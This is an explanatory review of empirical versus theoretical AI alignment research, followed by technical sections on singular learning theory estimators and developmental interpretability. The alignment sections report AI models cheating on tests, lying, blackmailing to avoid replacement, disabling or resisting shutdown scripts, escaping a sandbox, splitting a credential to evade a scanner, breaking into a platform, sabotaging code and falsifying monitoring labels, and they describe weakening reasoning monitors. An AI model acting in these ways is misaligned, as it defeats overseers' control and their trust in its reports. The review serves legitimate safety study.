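The argument was about which systems to study, not whether to use experiments or theory. Christiano thought the existing ideas for aligning such systems were too undeveloped for anyone to know which experiments to run. Six years later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described an "iterative, empirical approach", in which researchers try to align highly capable models and learn from what works and what doesn't.

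The case for this approach now has four premises:

- The first dangerous systems will resemble today's.
- Experiments expose mistakes quickly, while a theory can be wrong or irrelevant for years without anyone noticing.
- No theoretical program has yet changed how developers train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.
- Little time remains.

### Continuity

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, but now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history.

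*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, states the assumption more exactly: general capabilities will not jump sharply as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI sped up the research. If the assumption holds, developers need to prepare only for the next few increases in scale, and can test their assumptions at each one. The strategy covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work.

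The best test of this premise so far came when developers greatly increased reinforcement learning. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes the early results as worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced. Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. Over the following months, Anthropic's researchers made simple fixes, adding example data, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. In tests for sabotage and blackmail, misbehaviour fell to nearly zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

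### Feedback

In 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside neural networks, gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the decision partly through the team's work on sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that researchers hope are meaningful. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately a few features could reproduce the original activity. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was enough or what an improvement meant.

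The team learned more when it applied the method to a practical task. It had predicted that a classifier built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Nanda's team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a test on current models that should track progress toward a real safety goal, and checking after about two weeks whether a project is making progress.

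Another of its examples concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. A theorist who took the original behaviour as evidence of a drive for self-preservation could have spent a long time explaining something that wasn't there. (The clarification didn't work on every system. Another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.)

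Mathematicians catch mistakes in theoretical work by checking proofs and finding counterexamples. But these methods can't show that a correct theorem describes the wrong kind of system, which is the mistake the empirical camp worries about.

### The record of theory

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the obvious standard of comparison for theoretical alignment programs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind established the method, and Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls it key to training early AI assistants. No theoretical program has produced anything comparable, and Resolution's founders concede that alignment theory at nonprofits hasn't. MONA comes closest among the causal-incentive results, but its designers don't recommend it for current systems.

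*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives some examples of understanding that led to better models. It credits the discovery of induction heads, components that continue patterns seen earlier in a text, with improvements to an alternative family of language models. But these examples concern performance more than safety. Researchers also found induction heads by examining trained networks, so the examples support studying real models at least as much as they support theory.

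A stronger objection, from a commenter on the DeepMind post, was that people can rarely predict the uses of a fundamental discovery. Newton, for example, could not have justified mechanics by its effects on the world before inventing it. Nanda's team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. The team also said it would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if the method verifiably worked. On this view, theory's poor record so far justifies putting fewer people on it but doesn't show that it will fail.

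### Time

Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They therefore want "anytime" safety measures, which a company could quickly add to its existing training process. They accept that some theoretical approaches might offer more general guarantees, but doubt that they will be ready in time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a satisfactory theory of how networks generalize is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. Until then, he considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves.

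Short timelines don't settle the matter, though. Resolution's founders also think superintelligence may be only a few years away and see this as a reason to start a large theory organization immediately.

### How well current methods hold

According to Pachocki, companies mainly use two kinds of alignment training. The first uses reinforcement learning, in which graders, usually other AIs, reward a model for following written principles. This works well on average but depends on the training covering the right situations. In the second, developers rely on what the model learned from text, for example by steering it towards the well-behaved characters it can imitate. But further training on very hard goals can teach the model to twist good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

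There is good evidence that models are becoming better aligned. Leike reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned during 2025, as measured by tests in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another grades the result. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The measurements are hard to trust because models can recognize when they are being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower if the subtraction itself made the model behave worse, although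 Nanda's team doubts this. Claude Opus 4.5 gives better evidence of real progress. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making the model suspicious of tests, and the finished model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on a public website. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and reassembled it later.

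OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reads the full record of the model's work. When the company recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor. The empirical method worked as intended here, but it worked because access was limited and the damage was small.

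The same month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki notes that the agents followed the rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of values they had learned in different settings. Anthropic published four case studies that July in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Case studies show that such behaviour still happens, but they don't measure how often.

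Monitoring models' written reasoning, one of the main safeguards, is also getting weaker. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning it monitors, so that training gives its models no direct incentive to hide anything there. The argument behind MONA is also about incentives and is much like this one. But models now mix reasoning with messages that developers do have to supervise, they are better at controlling what they write, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki concluded in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

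### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy describes the empirical approach as a loop in which developers find a new capability by any means that works, align the resulting system, test it, and repeat. She objects to this approach for three reasons, even if companies follow it carefully.

On secrecy, she objects that a new capability may leak before anyone has learned to align it, and less careful developers will then build on it. She compares this to making a virus more dangerous to study it. Theoretical discoveries can leak too, but turning them into dangerous systems usually takes more work. In a small example of a leak, OpenAI's long-running model publicly posted a better way to train a small language model, for a contest to do so in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but six later record-setting entries cited it. Pachocki also acknowledges that progress on alignment has been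 closely tied to progress on capabilities, which makes it hard to have one without the other.

She also doubts that anyone can measure alignment, since an AI might cooperate only while people have power over it. Even for an AI that isn't pretending, tests give limited assurance. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, the highest failure rate $p$ compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

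$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx0.003$$

That would still allow about 3,000 failures in a million similar situations, and the calculation doesn't cover situations unlike the tests. Kosoy concludes that developers need tools that can detect any unintended motive inside a model, and a reason to trust those tools. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda sees no path to understanding AIs' thoughts that deeply and reliably. Nanda's team replies that partial understanding can still reduce the risk a great deal, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. That is a good reason to use the tools, but it doesn't provide the assurance Kosoy asks for.

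Kosoy's remaining objection is that a sudden change in design could make earlier alignment methods useless. Researchers might then be stuck for a long time with a powerful system they can't align, while others race ahead. The growth of reinforcement learning is evidence against this, since fixes for misbehaving models arrived within months. But companies had already released several of those models, and doing the same with a much more dangerous system would have been disastrous.

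### Behaviour nobody can check

Resolution calls the companies' methods "essentially reactive". They work, but there is no principled account of whether or when they will stop working. Developers can observe a model in training and in tests they control, but they must assume it will also behave well in long projects out in the world. Resolution wants reasons for that assumption. It hopes to prove that certain training methods would lead to safe behaviour under stated assumptions, not that neural networks are safe. It then hopes to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

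Some of the companies' own researchers share the worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that the failures so far have been the easy kind because people could see them. Models have written down their bad intentions or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. He expects later models to hide such behaviour better. In early 2024 he had estimated a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from long-term reinforcement learning in which gaining resources and power helps a model succeed. By late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun that kind of training, so their success up to then was weak evidence about its risks.

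Leike agrees that current methods will work less well once people can't understand what a model is doing. He argues that people only need to align an AI as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they could still check. Hubinger supports that plan but also wants people to work on the hard problems themselves. Most of the work he recommends is experimental, such as deliberately creating models with hidden flaws and learning to predict which training causes them. So one can accept Resolution's objection without concluding that theory is the best response.

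Neither camp thinks alignment is solved, and they overlap. Everitt, Kenton and Farquhar, whose work on causal incentives is among the theoretical programs, helped to write Google DeepMind's strategy. The real disagreements are about five questions:

- Will alignment methods carry over to the first systems capable of catastrophe, or will a change in design break them?
- Can good behaviour where people can check it, plus a partial view of a model's internals, justify trust where they can't?
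- Will serious mistakes show up while people can still recover from them?
- Do experiments on ever more capable models teach enough about safety to make up for the dangerous knowledge they spread?
- Can theorists produce something specific enough to change how developers train a model before it is too late to matter?

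## How reliable estimates of the local learning coefficient are

To apply singular learning theory to real models, researchers need to measure the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings near a trained network with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss is reduced. For language models, they can only estimate it.

Estimates of the local learning coefficient could be useful in three ways. The values could be correct, which matters for calculations with the free-energy formula. The estimates could rank networks, or parts of one network, correctly by complexity even if every value is wrong. Or their rises and falls during training could reflect real changes in what the network does.

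### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ by disturbing the trained parameters $w^*$ and measuring how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of data samples, $\beta$ is an "inverse temperature", and the average is over random settings $w$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

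This distribution favours settings that have a low loss and are close to $w^*$.

The estimator works because of the volume law. If the volume of settings with an excess loss below $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^\lambda$, their density at $x$ is proportional to $x^{\lambda-1}$. Leaving out the pull towards $w^*$ and writing $\tau=n\beta$, the average excess loss is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty x\cdot x^{\lambda-1}e^{-\tau x}\,dx}{\int_0^\infty x^{\lambda-1}e^{-\tau x}\,dx}=\frac{\lambda}{\tau}$$

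Multiplying by $\tau$ gives $\lambda$.

Lau and colleagues set $\beta=1/\log n$. At this temperature, the average of $nL_n(w)$ is about $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$, which matches the main terms of the free-energy formula. The estimate is the average increase in loss at the perturbed parameters multiplied by $n\beta$, which is about 72,400 for a million samples. If the average increase is 0.001, the estimate is about 72, and an error of 0.0001 in that average changes the estimate by about 7.

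The term with $\gamma$ is called localization. It keeps the samples from drifting to a different solution, but it also lowers the estimate. As Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) calculate in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a direction in which the loss has curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

instead of the full $\tfrac12$. If $n\beta=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=100$, directions with curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 contribute about 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05.

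To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent:

1. Start at the trained setting $w^*$.
2. Pick a small batch of data and calculate the gradient of its loss.
3. Move the parameters by
$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{2}\left(-n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\right)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$$
where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise.
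4. Repeat hundreds or thousands of times, discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

Older methods calculate the gradient on the whole dataset and reject some moves so that the samples follow the right distribution. SGLD does neither, which makes it practical for large networks. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) notes that skipping these steps removes the formal guarantee that the samples follow that distribution.

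### Where practice departs from the theorem

Watanabe proved in 2013 that the estimator's average error approaches zero as $n$ grows without limit. The theorem assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum of the expected loss and that the samples come from a bounded neighbourhood of it. Gaussian localization doesn't confine samples to such a neighbourhood, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply even with a perfect sampler.

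Developers usually stop training before a network reaches a minimum, and this can make the estimate negative. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(u-0.1)^2$, for which $\lambda=\tfrac12$, but training stopped at $u=0$. With $n\beta=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=100$, the formula gives about −4.5, because most of the samples have a lower loss than the starting point. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) applied the estimator to networks that learned to predict their own internal activity as a second task. The two smallest networks had anomalous values when the second task was given the most weight, and the researchers suggested that training had never reached a point where the estimate made sense.

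The sampler can also diverge. If the loss grows as the fourth power of a parameter, its gradient grows as the cube. If each step, ignoring noise, takes $w$ to $w-0.01w^3$, a parameter that starts at 15 goes to −18.75, then 47, then −1,002. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that most convergence proofs for SGLD restrict how fast the gradient can grow, and that even simple multi-layer networks violate these restrictions. They call the method's success in practice an open theoretical problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adds that SGLD with a constant step size settles into a slightly wrong distribution even on very well-behaved losses. Its convergence proofs require steps that shrink over time.

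Finally, researchers have to choose $\beta$, $\gamma$, the step size and the number of steps. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, a larger $n\beta$ makes the estimate more local and less biased but noisier, and too small a value lets the sampler cross into another basin. The bias falls only as $1/\log(n\beta)$, so halving it from $n\beta=1{,}000$ requires raising $n\beta$ to a million. In practice, researchers often adjust the settings until the sampler is stable. The appendix of *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists a step size of 0.003 with $\gamma=5$ for one experiment and 0.0005 with $\gamma=1$ for another on the same question.

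### Networks with known answers

Researchers can check the estimator on deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients the mathematician Miki Aoyagi worked out exactly in 2024. These networks multiply their input by one matrix after another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but in a deep linear network many combinations of weights give the same result. With one unit per layer, for example, weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6.

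Furman and Lau report that the first tests of the estimator had recovered the true coefficient only in toy models with two parameters. In their own tests on a small nonlinear network, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples, SGLD gave nearly the same estimates as a slower method that uses the whole dataset and rejects bad moves. SGLD estimates also closely matched the theoretical values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

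But Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all of a network's best solutions, and Furman and Lau measured a randomly chosen solution. They expected the two values to be close but didn't know whether they were. Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose own coefficients they could calculate. They constructed "special" points, where the coefficient is as low as possible, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They also constructed "generic" points, where it is usually higher, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the calculation is too slow for larger ones.

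Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers. All of them had an average error near zero at some step size, but many of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step for each parameter, based on the training methods RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less from run to run, and ranked pairs of networks correctly more often. Hitchcock and Hoogland preferred RMSProp because its failures are easy to spot. If the step is too large, its estimates become impossibly high, whereas Adam's get worse gradually.

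The errors also depend on the kind of solution. SGLD underestimates the coefficient at special points and is accurate at generic ones, while the RMSProp and Adam versions overestimate it at generic points. Both patterns would tend to exaggerate the difference between a simple solution and a more complex one without reversing their order.

This benchmark favours the method because researchers who know the answer can tell which step size was right. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried a small language model, where the answer is unknown, so they could check whether the estimates were consistent but not whether they were correct. RMSProp gave consistent estimates for an attention head over the course of training, and plain SGLD did not.

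Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, ran a harsher test. They found an algorithm that calculates the exact coefficient for many models with two parameters, and applied it to small networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power. They then ran SGLD with the same settings on every network. These are the results for units that square their input:

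| Layers | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | −9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | −38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | −64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | −72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | −75.2% |

Every estimate was too low, including those for units that cube their input or raise it to the fourth power. SGLD was much better at ranking the coefficients. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues' results cover ten different exact values, and SGLD reversed only three of the 45 pairs. For example, with two layers, it ranked the cubing network (exact coefficient 0.188) below the fourth-power network (0.150). They note that SGLD is sensitive to its settings, so careful tuning might have reduced the errors, though without the exact values nobody would have known whether to tune the estimates up or down.

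### A test on a billion-parameter language model

Researchers have applied the estimator to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues at UCLA examined Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers released 154 checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The model's 144 components are 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately.

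They chose the task of closing nested brackets, as in "( [ ] )", because they could identify the components responsible without using the learning coefficient. They mainly used ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions change. They found 26 components that work in five stages, from recognizing the brackets to choosing the right closing one. Removing the part of the signal that records which brackets are still open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference.

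The samplers did badly when Ji and colleagues ran them with the standard settings of DevInterp, Timaeus's software library for these estimates (Snell and colleagues released version 2.0 in 2026). They ran 48 SGLD chains on five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints. After 160 steps, the chains had typically moved the weights by about three times the weights' own size, or seven times with a larger step. None ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions. Nearly every estimate was negative, with a median of −172 at one temperature and −544 at another. Pythia had learned to predict ordinary text, so it was not at a minimum of the bracket loss, and the sampler's downhill steps reduced that loss.

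In a separate sweep of all components and checkpoints, Ji and colleagues used a much higher temperature. When they ran a chain on the whole final model, the loss rose from 1.38 to an average of 10.56. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,304 possible word fragments would score 10.83, so the sampler was measuring a network after destroying almost all of its ability to predict text.

Stronger localization didn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their usual size requires a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, compared with the standard 100. At that strength, the loss hardly affects where the sampler goes, so the estimate mostly reflects the average curvature around $w^*$.

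These chains used plain SGLD. The RMSProp version did better in Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a similar version for its estimates on transformers. The negative estimates also depend on the use of bracket data; the model would be closer to a minimum on the kind of text Pythia trained on. The choice of data explains little of the distance the weights moved, because that movement came almost entirely from the noise, which is the same for any data.

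Ji and colleagues then measured the final model more carefully, using a slower sampler that rejects bad moves and disturbs the weights by about a tenth of their usual size. The resulting ranking of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ranking by ablation, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Some of this agreement reflects the difference between MLPs and the much smaller attention heads, but the correlation was still 0.51 among heads alone and 0.80 among MLPs alone.

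On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. That comparison used only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the artificial data, and nobody had established which components do the task in natural text. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when Ji and colleagues used disturbances of the same absolute size for every weight, instead of scaling them to each matrix. These finite estimates therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, although in theory $\lambda$ does not.

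### Curvature as a rival explanation

The estimates may add little information beyond the curvature of the loss, which statisticians were measuring long before singular learning theory. If the loss were exactly quadratic, possibly with some flat directions, the estimate would depend only on how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and would equal half the "effective number of parameters" that David MacKay defined in 1992.

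In Pythia, the bowl describes the loss very well close to the trained weights. When the weights were randomly disturbed by 2.5% of their usual size, the average rise in loss differed from the curvature prediction by a median of 0.04%. The difference grew to 0.65% for disturbances of 10% and about 10% for disturbances of 40%, many of which noticeably changed the model's predictions. The careful estimates ranked the components almost exactly as total curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997.

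Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that the number of directions in which the loss curves at a local minimum is at most $2\lambda$. For the loss $u^2+v^4$, only one direction curves, so $\lambda$ must be at least $\tfrac12$. Its actual value is $\tfrac34$, and the extra quarter comes from the flat direction $v$. Singular learning theory is distinctive because it counts such contributions, but Ji and colleagues found hardly any sign of them in Pythia. Even when they calculated the estimate for a colder sampler, which spends more of its time in the flat directions, everything beyond curvature typically made up about 0.03% of it.

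That finding partly reflects how close the samples stayed to the minimum. Any smooth loss resembles a bowl close enough to a minimum unless its curvature there is exactly zero, and the colder calculation moved the weights by only about 1% or 2% of their usual size. At 40%, the loss for one MLP rose 44% more than curvature predicted, but the samples no longer preserved the model's predictions. Flat directions could contribute meaningfully at distances in between, or for a sampler that moves far only in directions that preserve the predictions.

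A more basic problem is that the estimate never levels off. If the volume law held at the scale of the measurement, lowering the temperature would bring the estimate toward a single number, $\lambda$. In Pythia, the curvature part of the estimate instead grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $n\beta$ over the range Ji and colleagues emphasize, and faster beyond it. The model has directions of every degree of steepness, with no gap between those that matter and those that don't, so measuring at a lower temperature always counts more of them.

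### Value, order and change

Good evidence shows that estimates are accurate in deep linear networks, at least with a well-chosen step size. No such evidence exists for language models, and the lack of a plateau in Pythia suggests that a published value depends on the chosen temperature as well as the network. One test is to vary the temperature, localization and step size over several orders of magnitude, using more than one sampler, and look for a range in which the estimates agree. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also suggest freezing all but two of a network's weights and comparing the estimate for those two with the exact value. So far their algorithm can compute the exact value only when the loss is equivalent to a polynomial.

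The order of the estimates is better supported. It was mostly right in deep linear networks and in the two-parameter networks, even where the values were off by more than half. In Ji and colleagues' large sweep, averaging only the last 60 draws of each chain instead of every step nearly doubled the estimates but hardly changed the ranking of components (a correlation of 0.994). Estimates also differed in a plausible way in Lau and colleagues' image-recognition network, where training with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. But nobody knows the true order in that network, and a consistent ranking could reflect curvature or size instead of the learning coefficient.

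The correlations of 0.64 and 0.16 can't show whether the order is right, because ablation measures something else. If a network's output depends on a single weight, that weight contributes $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$ whether removing it would ruin the output or barely alter it. Ablation can also miss components that compensate for each other. For example, removing all eight heads in Pythia's first layer does far more damage than the separate effects of removing each one would suggest. The low correlation on natural text is still a reason not to assume that the coefficient identifies the important components. A fair test of the order would use nonlinear networks whose coefficients mathematicians have worked out, and the researchers would choose their sampler settings without knowing those coefficients.

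The most important question for developmental interpretability is whether changes in the estimate during training mean anything, and the Pythia results are mixed. Ji and colleagues compared changes in each component's total curvature between consecutive checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablating it. The typical correlation was 0.51, but it was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own ablation effect with the median for the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared.

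The SGLD estimates from the large sweep tracked one skill that none of the local measurements tracked. As training went on, the distance back to the last unclosed bracket became easier to read from the model's internal activity. After Ji and colleagues controlled for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the stage of training, the estimates still had a correlation of 0.46 with this skill. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the skill's slow growth but gave almost no information about when it grew fastest. The estimates also came from chains that had moved far from the trained network.

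Researchers could test whether changes in the coefficient are informative by using it to predict when a network's behaviour will change in several training runs with different random starting points. People who had not seen the predictions would then look for the changes. The coefficient would have to predict their timing better than the loss, the size of the weights and ordinary curvature do, which are all easier to measure.

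## What developmental interpretability has found in trained networks

Most experiments in developmental interpretability use small networks, where researchers can compare the local learning coefficient with the results of other methods. A change in the coefficient matters more if the theory predicted it, and if an easier measurement, such as the loss or its curvature, would not have shown it.

### Stages in small transformers

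Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and treated each plateau in the smoothed curve as a boundary between stages. Then they looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
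|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which word fragment usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use each fragment's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads formed that look back at the previous fragment |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which continue a sequence seen earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

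They also trained a 50,000-parameter transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them. In two later stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Five training runs of each model went through similar stages.

The theory suggested where to look for boundaries but did not predict what would form between them. Other researchers had already found induction heads in this kind of model. The boundaries also depend on the amount of smoothing and the spacing between checkpoints.

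In some stages, the coefficient fell. The free-energy formula allows this if the loss stays the same, but in the regression model the loss was falling too. A solution with both a lower loss and a lower coefficient has lower free energy at every sample size, so the formula can't explain why training reached it so late. Hoogland and colleagues call this an open problem.

In the regression model, standard curvature statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries, but two were clearly visible in the loss, so the coefficient was needed to find at most two. The coefficient added more in the language model, where the loss curve did not show the boundaries clearly.

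### One attention head at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied the same kind of language model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). To get a coefficient for a single head, they let the sampler change only that head's weights. They could also calculate the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code.

When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads automatically by how their coefficients changed during training, the groups matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients had memorized more multigrams (common sequences of text fragments, sometimes with gaps), while heads with lower coefficients did simpler things, such as matching brackets. The researchers discovered this relationship between coefficient and function rather than predicting it in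 advance.

They did make predictions about code. Because code repeats names and syntax, they expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on ordinary text, and heads that had memorized multigrams rare in code to have lower ones. Both predictions were right. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it specialized in patterns common there. Removing that head most damaged the network's predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

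The same method led Wang and colleagues to a new circuit. They measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. From the third stage on, these coefficients fell relative to those for ordinary text, especially in the first-layer multigram heads. They concluded that these heads were starting to work with second-layer heads on more complex multigrams, and other interpretability methods supported this conclusion.

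Researchers could measure a head's coefficient without first guessing what the head did, which is an advantage over tests designed for one behaviour. Measuring curvature would have the same advantage, and in the later study of Pythia-1B, curvature ranked components in almost exactly the same order as careful estimates of the coefficient did.

### When one solution replaces another

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned a general method and then lost it. Each problem was based on a hidden list of eight numbers, drawn from a fixed set of $M$ lists. A network can memorize the lists and work out which one fits, or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any list. Memorizing gives more accurate predictions in training but fails on new lists. With $M$ between 16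 and 128, a transformer with 2.65 million parameters first came close to ridge regression in its predictions and then switched to memorizing. With 362 or more lists, it stayed with ridge regression.

Other researchers had already observed this switch. Carroll and colleagues explained it by the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, in which ridge regression, the simpler solution, is favored early in training. If this explanation is right, the coefficient of the memorizing solution should grow with $M$ and overtake that of ridge regression at about the point where the switching begins. It did, although it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 lists.

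The formula also implies that the network should end up memorizing with any finite number of lists, but with 362 or more it never did. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether the network needed more training, lacked capacity, or differed from a Bayesian learner in some more basic way.

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get new ones right. Researchers outside Timaeus ran two tests of whether singular learning theory explains grokking.

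In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen and three co-authors trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime $p$. With $p=53$, they averaged the results of 100 runs. The coefficient, estimated only from training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved. Total curvature, a simpler measure, followed it closely until grokking was over, so it would have been enough to detect the change. Afterwards, curvature rose while the coefficient kept falling.

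They also derived formulas for the coefficient. For a network with $K$ hidden units, the generalizing solution should have

$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

and the memorizing one at most $pK/2$. The final estimates grew in proportion to both $p$ and $K$, as predicted. But with $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, the formulas give about 80,900 for generalizing and at most about 27,100 for memorizing. That is the reverse of the order needed to explain grokking as a move to a simpler solution. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed. The evidence that grokking lowers the coefficient therefore comes from the estimates and not from the formulas.

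In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Anish Lakkapragada of Yale asked whether singular learning theory could predict how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same kind of problem, 168 grokked, and the time they took was only weakly related to the change in free energy. The idea came from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between two states, but the experiment did not measure any barrier. A second test, with 60 toy networks, was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions.

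The clearest advance prediction comes from *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which extends the free-energy argument to reinforcement learning agents. It predicts that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. When agents were trained in a small grid world, regret fell and the coefficient rose, both in steps. The drops in regret already show when the stages occur, so the coefficient mainly adds evidence that the policies became more complex.

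### What counts as a phase transition

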